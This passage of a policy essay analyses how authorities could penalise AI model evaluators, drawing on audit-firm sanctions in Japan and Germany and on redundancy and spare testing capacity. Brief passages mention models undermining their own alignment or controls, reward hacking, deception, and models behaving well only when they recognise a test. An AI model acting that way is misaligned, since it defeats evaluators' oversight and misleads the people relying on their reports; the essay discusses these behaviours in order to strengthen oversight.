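California's law on verification organisations lets an agency suspend or end an evaluator's designation but lists no milder penalty, and Illinois has no penalty for auditors. Graduated penalties, which rise in severity, would fill the gap. Most leave the evaluator working, so an authority can respond to a lapse without losing all the evaluator's tests. In the earlier worked example, the $4 million fine was too small to deter the evaluator, and the authority didn't dare to use the $20 million exclusion. A ban on new clients that cost the evaluator $8 million would have worked, and the evaluator could have continued its current tests.

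Milder penalties also suit minor faults. An authority whose only penalty is exclusion will probably ignore a badly documented test, because closing an organisation over it would seem absurd. The evaluator could then be careless in small ways for years before anyone acted.

Audit regulators have imposed temporary bans on very large firms. Japan suspended one of its four biggest audit firms for two months in 2006, and a year later the firm no longer existed. Germany barred EY from some new audits for two years, but EY kept growing.

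### Japan's two-month suspension

ChuoAoyama PricewaterhouseCoopers, PwC's Japanese affiliate, audited Kanebo, a cosmetics and textile maker. According to the Financial Services Agency's *Disciplinary Actions against an Audit Firm and Certified Public Accountants* (2006), the partners in charge of the audit wilfully certified Kanebo's false reports for five financial years, the last ending in March 2003. On 10 May 2006 the agency ordered the firm to stop most of the audits that Japanese law requires, from 1 July to 31 August. It revoked the registrations of two partners and suspended a third for a year. It also told the firm to report on its internal systems and plan improvements, so it evidently expected the firm to survive.

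The order covered 2,300 of the firm's largest clients, according to Accounting Today's *Japan's Misuzu Audit Disbands*. Clients began leaving more than five weeks before the suspension started. The Japan Times' *ChuoAoyama faces uncertain future as clients defect to rivals* (2006) reports that Shiseido, a competitor of Kanebo, was moving to KPMG's Japanese affiliate, though Shiseido claimed it had been considering a change before the penalty.

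PwC then set up a new Japanese audit firm that the other clients could move to. The firm would open on 1 July, the day the suspension began, and take in some of ChuoAoyama's accountants (The Japan Times' *U.S. accounting firm to try again* (2006)).

*Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) found that about a quarter of ChuoAoyama's clients left after the suspension. Larger companies and those with better growth prospects were more likely to leave. Because lawsuits against auditors play almost no role in Japan, the researchers took the departures as evidence that clients care about their auditor's reputation for good work.

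The firm renamed itself Misuzu that September, but a second scandal followed, at a brokerage it audited. Misuzu disbanded in 2007. Its 2,400 remaining staff went to the other three large firms, according to Accountancy Age's *Misuzu operations formally halt in Japan*.

The suspension was only one cause of the collapse. The firm had been losing credibility since some of its accountants were arrested in 2005, and the second scandal might have caused the collapse anyway. But the suspension gave every affected client a deadline for considering another auditor, and clients that had made the effort to find one had little reason to return.

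The case also shows that a regulator can act against one of only four large firms. Japan was left with three large firms and PwC's newcomer, which is close to the outcome American officials had apparently feared a year earlier. The agency doesn't seem to have chosen that outcome. It imposed a two-month penalty, which helped cause the firm's permanent exit.

### Germany's ban on new clients

Wirecard, a Munich payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after disclosing that €1.9 billion in cash and half of its revenue did not exist. The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023) reports that EY had given Wirecard clean audits for more than a decade.

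On 31 March 2023 a panel of Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found breaches of professional duty in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each. Seven others avoided a decision by handing in their licences. The panel also barred the firm for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest entities, a category that includes listed companies, banks and insurers. German law did not let the body name the firm, but newspapers identified it at once.

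The ban exempted contract renewals, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*, so existing clients could stay with EY. Deutsche Bank's *Information on the existing duration of service of the signing auditors* (2026) shows that the bank used EY for every financial year from 2020 to 2025.

EY did suffer. It had already lost Commerzbank, the asset manager DWS and the state bank KfW after the scandal, and The Irish Times reported that it had won no significant new audits since. According to EY's *Transparenzbericht 2024* (2024), its German revenue from audits and related work rose 8 per cent to €714 million in the year to June 2023, and less than 1 per cent to €720 million the year after.

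The ban ran until March 2026, so it presumably took effect about a year after the panel's decision. wallstreetONLINE's *EY wächst in Deutschland trotz Wirecard-Sanktionen leicht* reports that the ban cost EY revenue, but that the firm's total German revenue still grew by 2.3 per cent in the year to June 2025. The insurer Allianz had by then decided to propose EY as its auditor for 2027.

### When a mild penalty turns fatal

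EY's two-year penalty in Germany was easier to survive than ChuoAoyama's two-month penalty in Japan because it required nothing of EY's existing clients, while the Japanese one interrupted work that clients needed. Other differences may have mattered too. ChuoAoyama's partners had wilfully certified false accounts, whereas The Irish Times reports that the German regulator did not formally decide whether EY had acted with intent or negligence. PwC also set up a rival to ChuoAoyama, its own affiliate. Two cases can't separate these causes, but an authority that wants a firm to survive should be wary of any penalty that makes all the firm's clients look for a replacement at once.

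If officials think that a suspension may drive away enough clients to close the evaluator, they will hesitate to suspend it for the same reason that they hesitate to exclude it.

AI evaluators are probably more exposed to this than audit firms. ChuoAoyama could lose a quarter of its clients and still have well over a thousand. Irregular is known to have worked for four of the large developers, so it would lose a similar share if just one of them left. An evaluator that lives on donations could lose donors in the same way, especially since several evaluators share the same ones.

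### A ladder for AI evaluators

The seven penalties below are listed in order of severity. The order is approximate because a penalty's severity depends on the evaluator's size and how specialised it is.

| Penalty | What it costs the evaluator | What testing it removes | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published finding of fault | Reputation, and perhaps clients or donors | None directly | An authority with the power to name evaluators |
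| Repeat of the work at the evaluator's expense | Staff time and computing power | Other tests that the same staff would have run | A developer through its contract; a designating agency |
| Outside monitor | The monitor's fees, and slower work | Little | A designating agency; prosecutors in a settlement |
| Bar on named individuals | Experienced staff, who lose their work as evaluators | Little in a large firm, but perhaps a whole team's work in a small one | A body that certifies individuals; a developer, by refusing them access |
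| Bar on new engagements | Growth, then income as contracts end | None at first, then more as contracts end | A designating agency; a body that assigns evaluators |
| Suspension in one risk area | Its income and standing in that area | All its tests for that risk | An agency that approves evaluators by type of work |
| Exclusion with a handover period | All its evaluation work | All its tests, after the handover | A licensing authority whose licence developers must insist on |

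Some of these powers don't exist yet. For example, nobody certifies individual AI evaluators, so for now only a developer or an employer could bar a specific person from the work.

The German penalty would need some adaptation to work as the fifth rung. An audit firm's clients usually stay for years, so a ban on new engagements leaves most of its work in place. But AI evaluators often work on one model at a time. Irregular's typical assignment takes two or three days, so a two-year ban on new contracts would have left it without work within a week. An authority copying the ban would have to define a "new" contract as one involving a developer or a type of risk that the evaluator hadn't worked on before, so that the evaluator could keep testing successive models for its existing clients.

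A suspension in one risk area also affects some evaluators more than others. It would have little effect on a consultancy with ten other lines of business, but it could amount to exclusion for a company like Irregular, whose known evaluation work is mostly about hacking.

An outside monitor takes away almost none of an evaluator's capacity for testing, which makes this penalty attractive for an evaluator that nobody can replace. KPMG had to accept a monitor for three years as part of its settlement. The monitor of an AI evaluator would need to understand the tests and see the developer's secrets, but most people who qualify work for other evaluators or for developers. A rival evaluator's employee might learn a lot from the job, and a developer's employee would be monitoring an evaluator that is supposed to check developers. A retired specialist or someone from a government institute would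 be a better choice.

Even exclusion, the most severe penalty, can do less damage if the evaluator has time to hand over its work. It could finish tests that are nearly complete and give its successor its methods and notes, with the developer's consent where they contain secrets. Suppose a replacement needs eight months to get ready. If the excluded evaluator works under supervision for the first five, the public goes without the tests for only three. But an organisation with nothing left to lose may do careless work or leak what it knows. An authority should therefore allow no handover after a deliberate leak, and in other cases should have someone else check whatever the evaluator produces during the handover.

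### Quality reviews and a pause in new work

Kalkar and colleagues give the most detailed proposal for penalising AI evaluators. They want an oversight body to inspect each designated evaluator's work regularly. It would look at a random selection of assignments, evaluations with especially serious consequences, and work that has drawn credible complaints. After each review, the body would accept the work, accept it subject to specified corrections, or find it materially deficient.

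The evaluator would get a deadline to correct minor problems. If its evidence didn't support its conclusions, it would have to reanalyse the results or run more tests at its own expense. Serious or repeated deficiencies would lead to a pause in new assignments and a review of its designation, which the body could revoke.

These steps match the second, fifth and seventh rungs of the ladder. The scheme has no outside monitor or handover period. It could reach the fourth and sixth rungs indirectly, because Kalkar and colleagues want a designation to cover only defined categories of work and to depend on the evaluator's staff holding current professional certificates. The body could remove only one category, and a certifying body could act against one person. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose several tiers of certification and separate endorsements for specialties, so an authority could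 move an evaluator down a tier or withdraw one endorsement.

Under Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, developers would pay into a common fund, and an administrator would assign evaluators to them. A developer could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it couldn't choose the replacement. An evaluator whose assignments were paused would therefore be less likely to lose its clients the way ChuoAoyama did. The administrator would also consider past reviews when assigning work, so an evaluator with a poor record would gradually lose business even without a formal penalty.

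The scheme is weaker on publicity. The oversight body would share trends in evaluators' performance as anonymous, aggregated data. That protects an evaluator from panic over a small mistake, but it gives up public naming, the easiest penalty on the ladder to impose. Donors and the public need to know which evaluator did the bad work. A reasonable compromise would keep minor corrections confidential and publish the evaluator's name when a review finds its work materially deficient.

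The length of a case also matters. Germany took almost three years after Wirecard's collapse to reach a decision. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's model releases at about two months, so a case that slow would span roughly sixteen releases. An authority would need temporary measures, such as supervising the evaluator's current tests, well before it knew who was at fault.

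### Three lapses

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can write malicious software, and a tool that the model needs crashes without anyone noticing. The evaluator reports that the model has little ability. A month later, it finds the fault and tells the developer and the authority. The evaluator should repeat the test at its own expense and publish a correction, and the authority should impose no further penalty. A harsher response would encourage other evaluators to keep quiet about their mistakes. If the same fault recurs after a warning, it is no longer just bad luck, and it makes sense to suspend the evaluator from that type of test until it has shown that its tools work.

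A concealed conflict of interest needs a different penalty, because repeating the work won't help if the same people do it. Suppose the leader of a test team owns shares in the developer and has hidden them from her employer. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that anyone who holds such shares, or whose close family does, should stay out of the evaluation. The authority should bar her from evaluation work and have someone else recheck her tests, and the organisation can carry on. But if its directors knew, barring only her would let them keep the benefit while an employee took the punishment. The authority should then name the organisation, appoint a monitor and stop it from taking on new developers. If the directors had also lied to the authority, excluding the organisation would be justified.

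A finding softened to keep a client is the hardest of the three cases to prove. Suppose testers got dangerous help from a model in seven of ten attempts, and the evaluator's report describes the help as "limited". The authority would have to compare the report with the raw results. Kalkar and colleagues would make this easier by requiring evaluators to record their methods and the evidence they need before testing begins, and to document any later change. If the evaluator had recorded that five successes would count as serious, it would have to explain why it did not count seven as serious.

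A ban modelled on the German one would be a poor penalty for this lapse, because the evaluator would keep the client it had favoured but could not take on others, making it more dependent on that client. A better penalty would make the evaluator hand over that developer's work but let it continue elsewhere under a monitor. The authority should also publish the original result, since people may be relying on the softened one. And it has to look at the developer's part, because a developer that had pressed for a softer report might otherwise get rid of an evaluator that knew too much and start again with a new one.

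### Why fines fit nonprofits badly

A fine on a company reduces its owners' profits, and the owners can replace the managers responsible. A nonprofit has no owners and pays a fine with money that donors gave it to run tests, so the fine may reduce the amount of testing without costing the people responsible any money.

Choosing the amount of a fine is also hard. METR, which raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, could pay $4 million and keep operating. The same fine would probably close a group of six people, which would exclude it with no handover of its work. Fines on companies can also be too small. EY's €500,000 fine was less than 0.1 per cent of one year's German revenue from audits and related work, though the fines on individual auditors must have hurt more.

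Part of the fine in KPMG's settlement took away the fees it had earned from the tax shelters. A nonprofit that accepts no money from developers has no such fees to give up. If it softens a finding, its motive is probably to keep its access or influence, so a penalty should target those.

Making a nonprofit repeat its work is a better penalty than a fine, because the money it spends gives the public a proper test. Publishing a finding against it can also work well if its donors and staff care about its reputation. Donors could hold back the next part of a grant until the evaluator has fixed the problem, although a large donor withdrawing completely might do as much damage as a client leaving. If the law allows fines, the money should pay for someone else to check the evaluator's past tests. It could go into the protected reserve that Kalkar and colleagues already want for replication and retesting.

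### If the top of the ladder isn't credible

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) gives the best-known theory of graduated penalties, which describes enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator begins at the base with persuasion and warnings. If the firm doesn't respond, the regulator moves up to fines and eventually to suspending or revoking its licence, and it becomes milder again when the firm cooperates. Most cases end near the base because firms know that harsher penalties would follow. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that a regulator could be mild when it had a severe penalty in reserve.

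If there are too few evaluators, an authority could lose the threat of exclusion that backs its lighter penalties. When an evaluator refuses an order to accept a monitor, the authority has to threaten something worse, and it may eventually have only exclusion left. An evaluator that knows it is irreplaceable can therefore refuse the monitor from the start.

In the worked example, exclusion costs the evaluator $20 million. Suppose that refusing a milder penalty leads to exclusion with probability q and otherwise has no consequence. An evaluator that cares only about money will comply if the milder penalty costs less than $20q million. It will repeat a test at a cost of $1 million if it thinks the chance of exclusion is above 5 per cent, but it will accept restrictions that cost $8 million only if it thinks the chance is above 40 per cent. A doubtful threat of exclusion can therefore still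 help enforce the mildest penalties, but it is much less effective at enforcing the middle ones, which are large enough to deter serious misconduct.

Some penalties don't need the evaluator's cooperation. The authority can publish a finding against an evaluator without the evaluator's agreement. If the law forbids developers from using a suspended evaluator for a certain kind of test, the authority can enforce the suspension against the developers, which have more to lose from breaking the law. A bar on an individual can be enforced the same way if developers must refuse that person access. These penalties work even if the authority is unwilling to exclude the whole organisation.

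These penalties may also be severe enough on their own. Japan ended two auditors' careers as registered accountants with an order that did not have to close their firm. The prospect of losing their profession could deter people from writing a softened report, whatever they expect to happen to their employer. An evaluator that works on four kinds of risk could lose several million dollars and the trust of its other clients if it were suspended from working on one of them.

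However, the threat of barring individuals has a weakness peculiar to AI. An accountant who loses his registration has few equally good jobs to go to, but a barred AI evaluator could work for a developer, probably for more money, unless the published finding puts employers off. So a bar will most deter people who want to remain independent evaluators, who are also the least likely to soften a finding for gain.

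Suspending an evaluator from only one risk area still leaves that area untested if no other evaluator covers it. If an authority suspended METR from testing autonomy, METR could continue its other projects, but the authority would lose the same autonomy tests as if it had excluded METR altogether.

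## Several evaluators per developer, and spare capacity across the field

An authority could suspend METR from autonomy testing without losing the tests if another organisation were ready to run them. In AI evaluation, this redundancy means having more than one qualified evaluator able to run the same test on the same developer's models. A developer can hire several evaluators and still have no redundancy if no two of them can run the same test.

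### Three ways to use several evaluators

A developer may have each evaluator test for a different risk, such as hacking or help with pathogens. It may instead have two evaluators test the same risk separately, or have one do the tests while another stays ready to take over. People describe all three arrangements as "multiple evaluators", but dividing up the risks provides no redundancy, since neither specialist can do the other's tests.

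Parallel testing gives the authority two opinions on each model and a replacement that already has access. A standby evaluator costs less and needs to see fewer secrets, but it offers no second opinion, and nobody can be sure it is ready until it has to start.

OpenAI's four assessors of November 2026 have different tasks, although OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes them all as evaluating alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on it. Apollo will ask whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*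 describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended).

The last two columns of the table are a judgement about who could stand in for whom, given the published tasks.

| Assessor | Task | Closest substitute | What the substitute would lack | Source for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Subversion in training, tests and internal use | METR | Records of internal use, because METR's alignment assessment covers one training run | Apollo Research |
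| METR | Misbehaviour of any kind in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Apollo Research | Approval to look beyond subversion | thezvi |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Apollo Research | Approval to review tests for other problems | Transluce |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | None | The task, and Goodfire's own software | thezvi |

If an authority barred Transluce halfway through its six-week pilot, which starts in early December, Apollo's team would still be at OpenAI and might well have the skill to finish the pilot. But OpenAI would have to approve new access for Apollo, and only three weeks would be left.

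Two organisations can also work on the same problem without producing two opinions. Mother Jones reports that researchers from METR and another nonprofit had six days on site in total to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They worked as one team, so their findings count as one opinion.

OpenAI has divided outside work by risk before. For GPT-5, it arranged assessments of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Dividing the risks is a sensible way to use scarce evaluators, but it leaves an authority with no replacement for an evaluator it wants to penalise.

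### How much spare capacity would be enough

A field can lose an evaluator without losing tests if it has enough spare capacity, meaning additional work that qualified evaluators could take on. For example, if five evaluators can together supply 100 staff-months of testing a year (a staff-month is one person's work for a month) and developers need 85, the field has 15 staff-months to spare.

| Evaluator | Capacity (staff-months) | What the field has left without it | Gap |
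|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 25 |
| B | 25 | 75 | 10 |
| C | 15 | 85 | None |
| D | 10 | 90 | None |
| E | 10 | 90 | None |

The field has 15 staff-months to spare, so an authority can exclude any evaluator that supplies 15 or less and still get all the work done. However, it can do this only once. If D and E had both taken the same shortcut, excluding both would leave the field 5 staff-months short.

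Before the authority could safely exclude A, the other four evaluators would need another 25 staff-months in total. The field would then have 125 staff-months, nearly a third of them spare in normal times. Five evaluators of equal size could cover the loss of any one with a total of just over 106, a fifth of them spare. Redundancy therefore requires much less spare capacity when no evaluator is much larger than the rest. Electricity grid operators plan by a similar rule, called N−1, which requires the network to keep working after it loses any single component, including the largest.

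The effect of new capacity also depends on which evaluator adds it. If donors pay for A to add 10 staff-months, the authority can exclude B without a gap, but excluding A still leaves a gap of 25 because A's new capacity is lost too. If C adds the 10 instead, the authority can still exclude B without a gap, and excluding A leaves a gap of 15.

These totals treat all staff-months as interchangeable, which can hide a serious shortage. Suppose that all 10 of E's staff-months are for biology, that developers need 8 of them, and that no other evaluator has the skill. Excluding E would stop the biology tests, even though the totals make it look like one of the easiest evaluators to exclude, with 90 staff-months left in the field against a demand of 85. The remaining evaluators would have 13 spare staff-months, but they couldn't use them for biology. An authority would need a separate count for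 each combination of developer and risk, including figures that evaluators don't usually publish, such as how much free time their biologists have.

### How fast a substitute could start

Staff-months measure how much work an evaluator can do but not when it can begin. Outside evaluators often get a week or two with a model before its release. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR had two weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 the following April. The UK institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers say they now get days where they used to get weeks.

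Anthropic needed roughly five weeks and OpenAI roughly nine to arrange embedded access, even for evaluators they knew. A substitute with twenty free specialists but no approved accounts would miss the release, while one with only four people who had approved accounts could at least run the most urgent tests. The eight-month wait for a replacement in the earlier worked example would span about four releases by a leading developer.

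Much of the work that causes this delay could be done before the emergency. OpenAI has to review each member of Transluce's embedded team for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest before the pilot begins. It could review a standby team the same way a year in advance. If developers also had to accept the security checks that Kalkar and colleagues want an oversight body to arrange, one check could clear an evaluator to work with all of them.

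The standard contract terms that Brundage and colleagues propose would also save weeks of negotiation, because a replacement evaluator could sign the same contract as its predecessor. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI, which should help a successor know what to ask for.

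Limited technical access to models also makes redundancy harder. Axios reports that evaluators often share a single connection to a model, with a cap on how often they can query it. A second evaluator on that connection would slow down the first. Hiring more testers therefore helps only if developers also provide more access.

A standby evaluator becomes less ready as its staff leave and developers change their systems. It could maintain its skills by testing models that anyone can download. METR has done this with the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models without the company's involvement, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The standby evaluator would still have to practise on the developer's own systems. Running one real test from start to finish each year would show whether its accounts worked and its staff knew what to do.

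### What a second opinion catches

Redundancy also helps before an authority wants to punish anyone, because one evaluator may notice what another missed. Suppose each of two evaluators misses a given fault in a model 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, they both miss it 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the benefit is smaller. With a miss rate m and a correlation ρ between their errors, the chance that both miss the fault is

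m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

A correlation of 0 means that one evaluator's errors don't help predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same faults. At 0.5, the chance that both miss a fault is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12 per cent, which is three times as high as for independent evaluators. If one evaluator misses the fault, the other has a 60 per cent chance of missing it too.

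A weaker second evaluator can be more useful than a stronger one if it is less likely to miss the same faults as the first. If the first evaluator missed 20 per cent of faults and the second missed 35 per cent, but their errors were independent, only 7 per cent of faults would get past both.

Second opinions can also expose an evaluator's misconduct. If one evaluator describes a model's help with malware as "limited" and another describes it as serious, an authority can check whether the first softened its finding. In the earlier worked example, the $4 million fine was enough once the authority caught more than half of lapses. Comparing reports might raise the detection rate that far, and the authority would then have less need to exclude evaluators.

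Using several evaluators also produces more false alarms. If two evaluators each wrongly report a danger in 5 per cent of safe models, and their errors are independent, at least one of them will do so for almost 10 per cent of safe models. Someone has to settle these disagreements, and Kalkar and colleagues propose a panel of one or more designated evaluators that had no part in the original work. The field would need still more qualified evaluators to staff it.

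### Why evaluators may make the same mistakes

Evaluators who use the same tools can make the same errors. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Mother Jones reports that one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' outputs often missed key details or were wrong or overconfident. If two evaluators used the same AI model to read the same records, its mistakes could mislead both of them.

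Evaluators may also think alike. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology that evaluators and developers' employees often share social networks and schools of thought about AI risk, which could produce an ideological "monoculture". *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) gives examples of ties between the two groups. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and AI companies told Curi that people who have worked at developers are well suited to evaluating models.

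A marriage doesn't make an investigation wrong, and an evaluator that refused to hire anyone from a developer would lose a lot of expertise. But if every evaluator hires from the same few companies, their new staff will share some assumptions about which dangers deserve attention. Shared donors, such as those of METR and FAR.AI, can have a similar effect, since a risk is easier to study when somebody wants to fund the work.

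Evaluators with nothing else in common still test the same model and get their evidence from the same developer. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could deceive two independent evaluators. If OpenAI withheld a record from both, neither would find the problem it revealed.

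The 0.5 in the calculation is therefore a guess, and the true figure probably differs between kinds of fault. An oversight body could estimate it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators on simulated cases mixed into their normal work, as forensic laboratories do. If several evaluators examined the same models, with faults known to the body but not to the evaluators, the body could count how often they missed the same faults. It could then pair evaluators whose mistakes overlapped least.

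An evaluator from outside the AI safety community might help. Curi reports that the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, and that its head of AI thinks too many evaluations look only at performance. The firm may know less than METR about how a model could deceive its developer. But its staff have probably had different training, and in the calculation above, the weaker evaluator with independent errors was the better partner.

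### Who pays for people to wait

Spare capacity means paying for people whose work nobody urgently needs. Suppose a standby team of six costs $1.8 million a year and could take over within a month. With the figures from the earlier example, excluding a bad evaluator is worth a net $8 million if the gap lasts one month. If the authority has to exclude an evaluator once every twenty years, the team's average benefit is $400,000 a year, far below its cost.

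The team could still be worth funding if its presence made the threat of exclusion credible and so prevented lapses. But nobody can measure how many lapses it prevented, so it would be easy to cut when budgets are tight. It would be better to keep the team busy with work that can wait, such as repeating old tests, improving methods and investigating past incidents. If an authority excluded an evaluator, the team would put that work aside and take over the urgent tests, so the loss would mostly be some delayed research.

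The pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would pay for much of this work. A law would require developers to pay in advance, with larger fees for more complex assessments, and a public body would approve the budget. The fund would have five accounts. The largest share would presumably go to ordinary evaluations. A protected reserve would pay for replication, incident response and retesting. Documented evidence of a risk would trigger spending from the reserve, and neither the developers that paid into the fund nor the original evaluator could veto the work.

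Another account would fund time-limited grants for shared methods and new entrants. Newcomers could spend the money on training and tests of their skill, and any public-interest methods they developed would be available to everyone on equal terms. The last two accounts would cover public reports and administration.

Evaluators would bid for the fund's assignments with detailed plans, and a committee would consider their skill, security and available capacity before comparing prices. If several qualified, the committee would rotate the work among them or choose competitively, without favouring those that already had it. With each rotation, the new evaluator would have to learn the developer's systems. After a few rounds, though, two or three evaluators would know each developer well enough to replace one another.

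One weakness of Kalkar and colleagues' scheme as a source of spare capacity is that it would pay evaluators for reaching milestones in assigned work, so one waiting for a call would earn nothing. The reserve would hold money for a second test, but money can't quickly produce a specialist with the right clearance. A retainer would fit better. Clients of cybersecurity companies already pay in advance for a team that can respond to an attack within an agreed time. The reserve could pay an evaluator a yearly fee to keep named, approved staff available within two weeks, and stop paying if the evaluator failed a drill.

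Until a law creates such a fund, the money has to come from donors or willing developers. Meta paid $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support six years of work by its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. A similar trust could pay for standby evaluators, and a developer that disliked their findings couldn't take the money back. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still depends on Meta for further payments, so a trust protects evaluators only until it runs low.

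Large consultancies could supply spare capacity more cheaply, because their staff can do other work in the meantime. Developers have even more people qualified to evaluate models. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, although Curi reports that some people think fierce competition makes this unlikely. A rival would have no reason to soften a finding, but it might exaggerate one, and it would learn secrets that its own researchers could use.

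### What redundancy costs

The simplest good argument against extra evaluators is that they make secrets harder to keep. With two embedded teams of six instead of one, twice as many outsiders could leak a developer's plans or be tricked by an attacker. Parallel testing can't avoid this. A standby evaluator adds much less risk, because it can have clearance, accounts and practice on older models without seeing anything current until it has to take over.

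Duplication is also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a developer had asked for a harder cybersecurity test built on unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. If two evaluators each bought ten, together they would spend $1 million to $2 million before testing anything.

France has long required companies that publish consolidated accounts to appoint two audit firms, which divide the work, review each other's part and sign a single opinion. André, Broye, Pong and Schatt (2016), in *Are Joint Audits Associated with Higher Audit Fees?*, found that large French companies paid more for their audits than similar companies in Britain and Italy, with no clear gain in quality. Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen (2009), in *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement*, found fewer signs of inflated profits at French companies that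 used one Big Four firm than at those that used none, and fewer still at those that used two. That suggests the choice of auditors matters as well as the number. Both studies infer quality from unusual accounting adjustments, which are only a rough guide. French auditors also share one audit, whereas parallel evaluators would each run their own tests. But a French company that loses one auditor still has another that knows its books, and an authority would want an AI developer that loses one evaluator to have another that knows its systems.

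AI evaluators could save money by sharing tests, but they would then share blind spots too. A replacement evaluator can start faster if it uses its predecessor's tools, but a second opinion is more valuable when it comes from different tools. Evaluators could get some of both benefits by sharing security procedures and the software that connects to a model and records its answers, while writing their own test questions and judging the results separately.

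A second evaluator can make the first one less careful, because each expects the other to catch its mistakes. Suppose both relax until they each miss 35 per cent of faults. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they would both miss about 24 per cent, which is worse than the 20 per cent that one careful evaluator missed alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators form consortia or use subcontractors when none has all the skills for an audit, which could make it even less clear who is responsible. Kalkar and colleagues would keep one lead organisation accountable. When evaluators test in parallel, each should sign its own report and submit it before seeing the other's, so that an authority can tell who missed what.

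Having several evaluators also gives a developer more chances to find a lenient one. A standby could add to the pressure on the current evaluator to be lenient, since the developer could remind it that a friendlier team was ready to start. The authority or the fund should therefore decide when the standby takes over. If a developer commissions two reports, the authority should receive both so that the developer can't withhold the harsher one.

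The most serious objection is that there aren't enough experts for two evaluators to test the same risk. Suppose there are four equally serious risks and four evaluators, and each evaluator finds 80 per cent of the faults in the risk it tests. If each takes a different risk, together they find 80 per cent of all the faults. If they work in pairs on two of the risks, they find 96 per cent of the faults in those two, even if their errors are independent, and none in the others, or 48 per cent overall. The first evaluator raises the detection rate for a risk by 80 percentage points, and the second raises it by only 16. A developer should therefore assign a second evaluator to one risk while leaving another untested only if the first risk is more than five times as serious, or more than ten times if the evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5.

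So OpenAI's division of work makes sense while evaluators are this scarce. Scarcity is a much weaker argument against having a standby evaluator, which could spend most of its time testing a different risk. Apollo could keep studying subversion while a few of its people learned METR's methods and got approval to use them. If an authority then suspended METR, some of Apollo's own work would have to wait, but nobody would have had to pay for two full sets of tests before the suspension.

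### When staff and tools outlive the evaluator

When an authority closes an evaluator, the evaluator's capacity need not all be lost. Staff from Andersen and Misuzu moved to other audit firms. In the capacity example, excluding Evaluator A removes 40 staff-months and leaves a gap of 25, so the gap would close if five-eighths of A's capacity moved to other evaluators in time. For Evaluator B, two-fifths would be enough. Making it easier for staff to move may therefore be cheaper than training dozens of extra people who might never be needed.

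AI evaluators' staff may not move as easily. Developers would probably try to hire them, often for more money, and every developer they had worked with might insist on approving them again under their new employer. An authority could ask developers to recognise existing clearances for, say, six months after an exclusion. It could also use the fund's reserve to pay other evaluators to take on whole teams, because people who already work well together will start faster than strangers.

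A plan for replacing an excluded evaluator also needs to cover its tools. The evaluator may own private test questions, software and records of earlier results, and some of these may contain a developer's secrets. Software buyers often have a supplier deposit its code with a third party, which releases it if the supplier goes out of business. Donors could require the same of evaluators they fund. Transluce already makes many of its tools public, so a successor could use those immediately, although public test questions can end up in a model's training data.

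Moving all the staff at once can make the penalty meaningless, because the people who hid a dangerous result may carry on under another name. The authority should clear people individually and keep out those responsible. Even then, easy transfers reduce what innocent employees lose when their organisation closes, so they have less reason to stop a colleague from cutting corners. The directors still have plenty to lose, and the authority may be more willing to act against them once it knows that the tests will continue.

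## Government testing as a fallback

If no private evaluator is ready to replace one that an authority wants to exclude, the government could run the tests itself. Public fallback capacity is government testing that can take over a private evaluator's work after the evaluator fails or an authority penalises it.

Governments do two other jobs in AI testing. As regulators, they set rules and penalise those who break them, which requires lawyers and inspectors but not necessarily anyone who can test a model. As routine testers, they choose and run their own tests, as the UK's AI Security Institute does. A routine tester has many of the skills needed to take over a private evaluator's unfinished assignment, but its staff already have work to do, and the assignment may depend on records and methods they have never seen.

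### What a takeover requires

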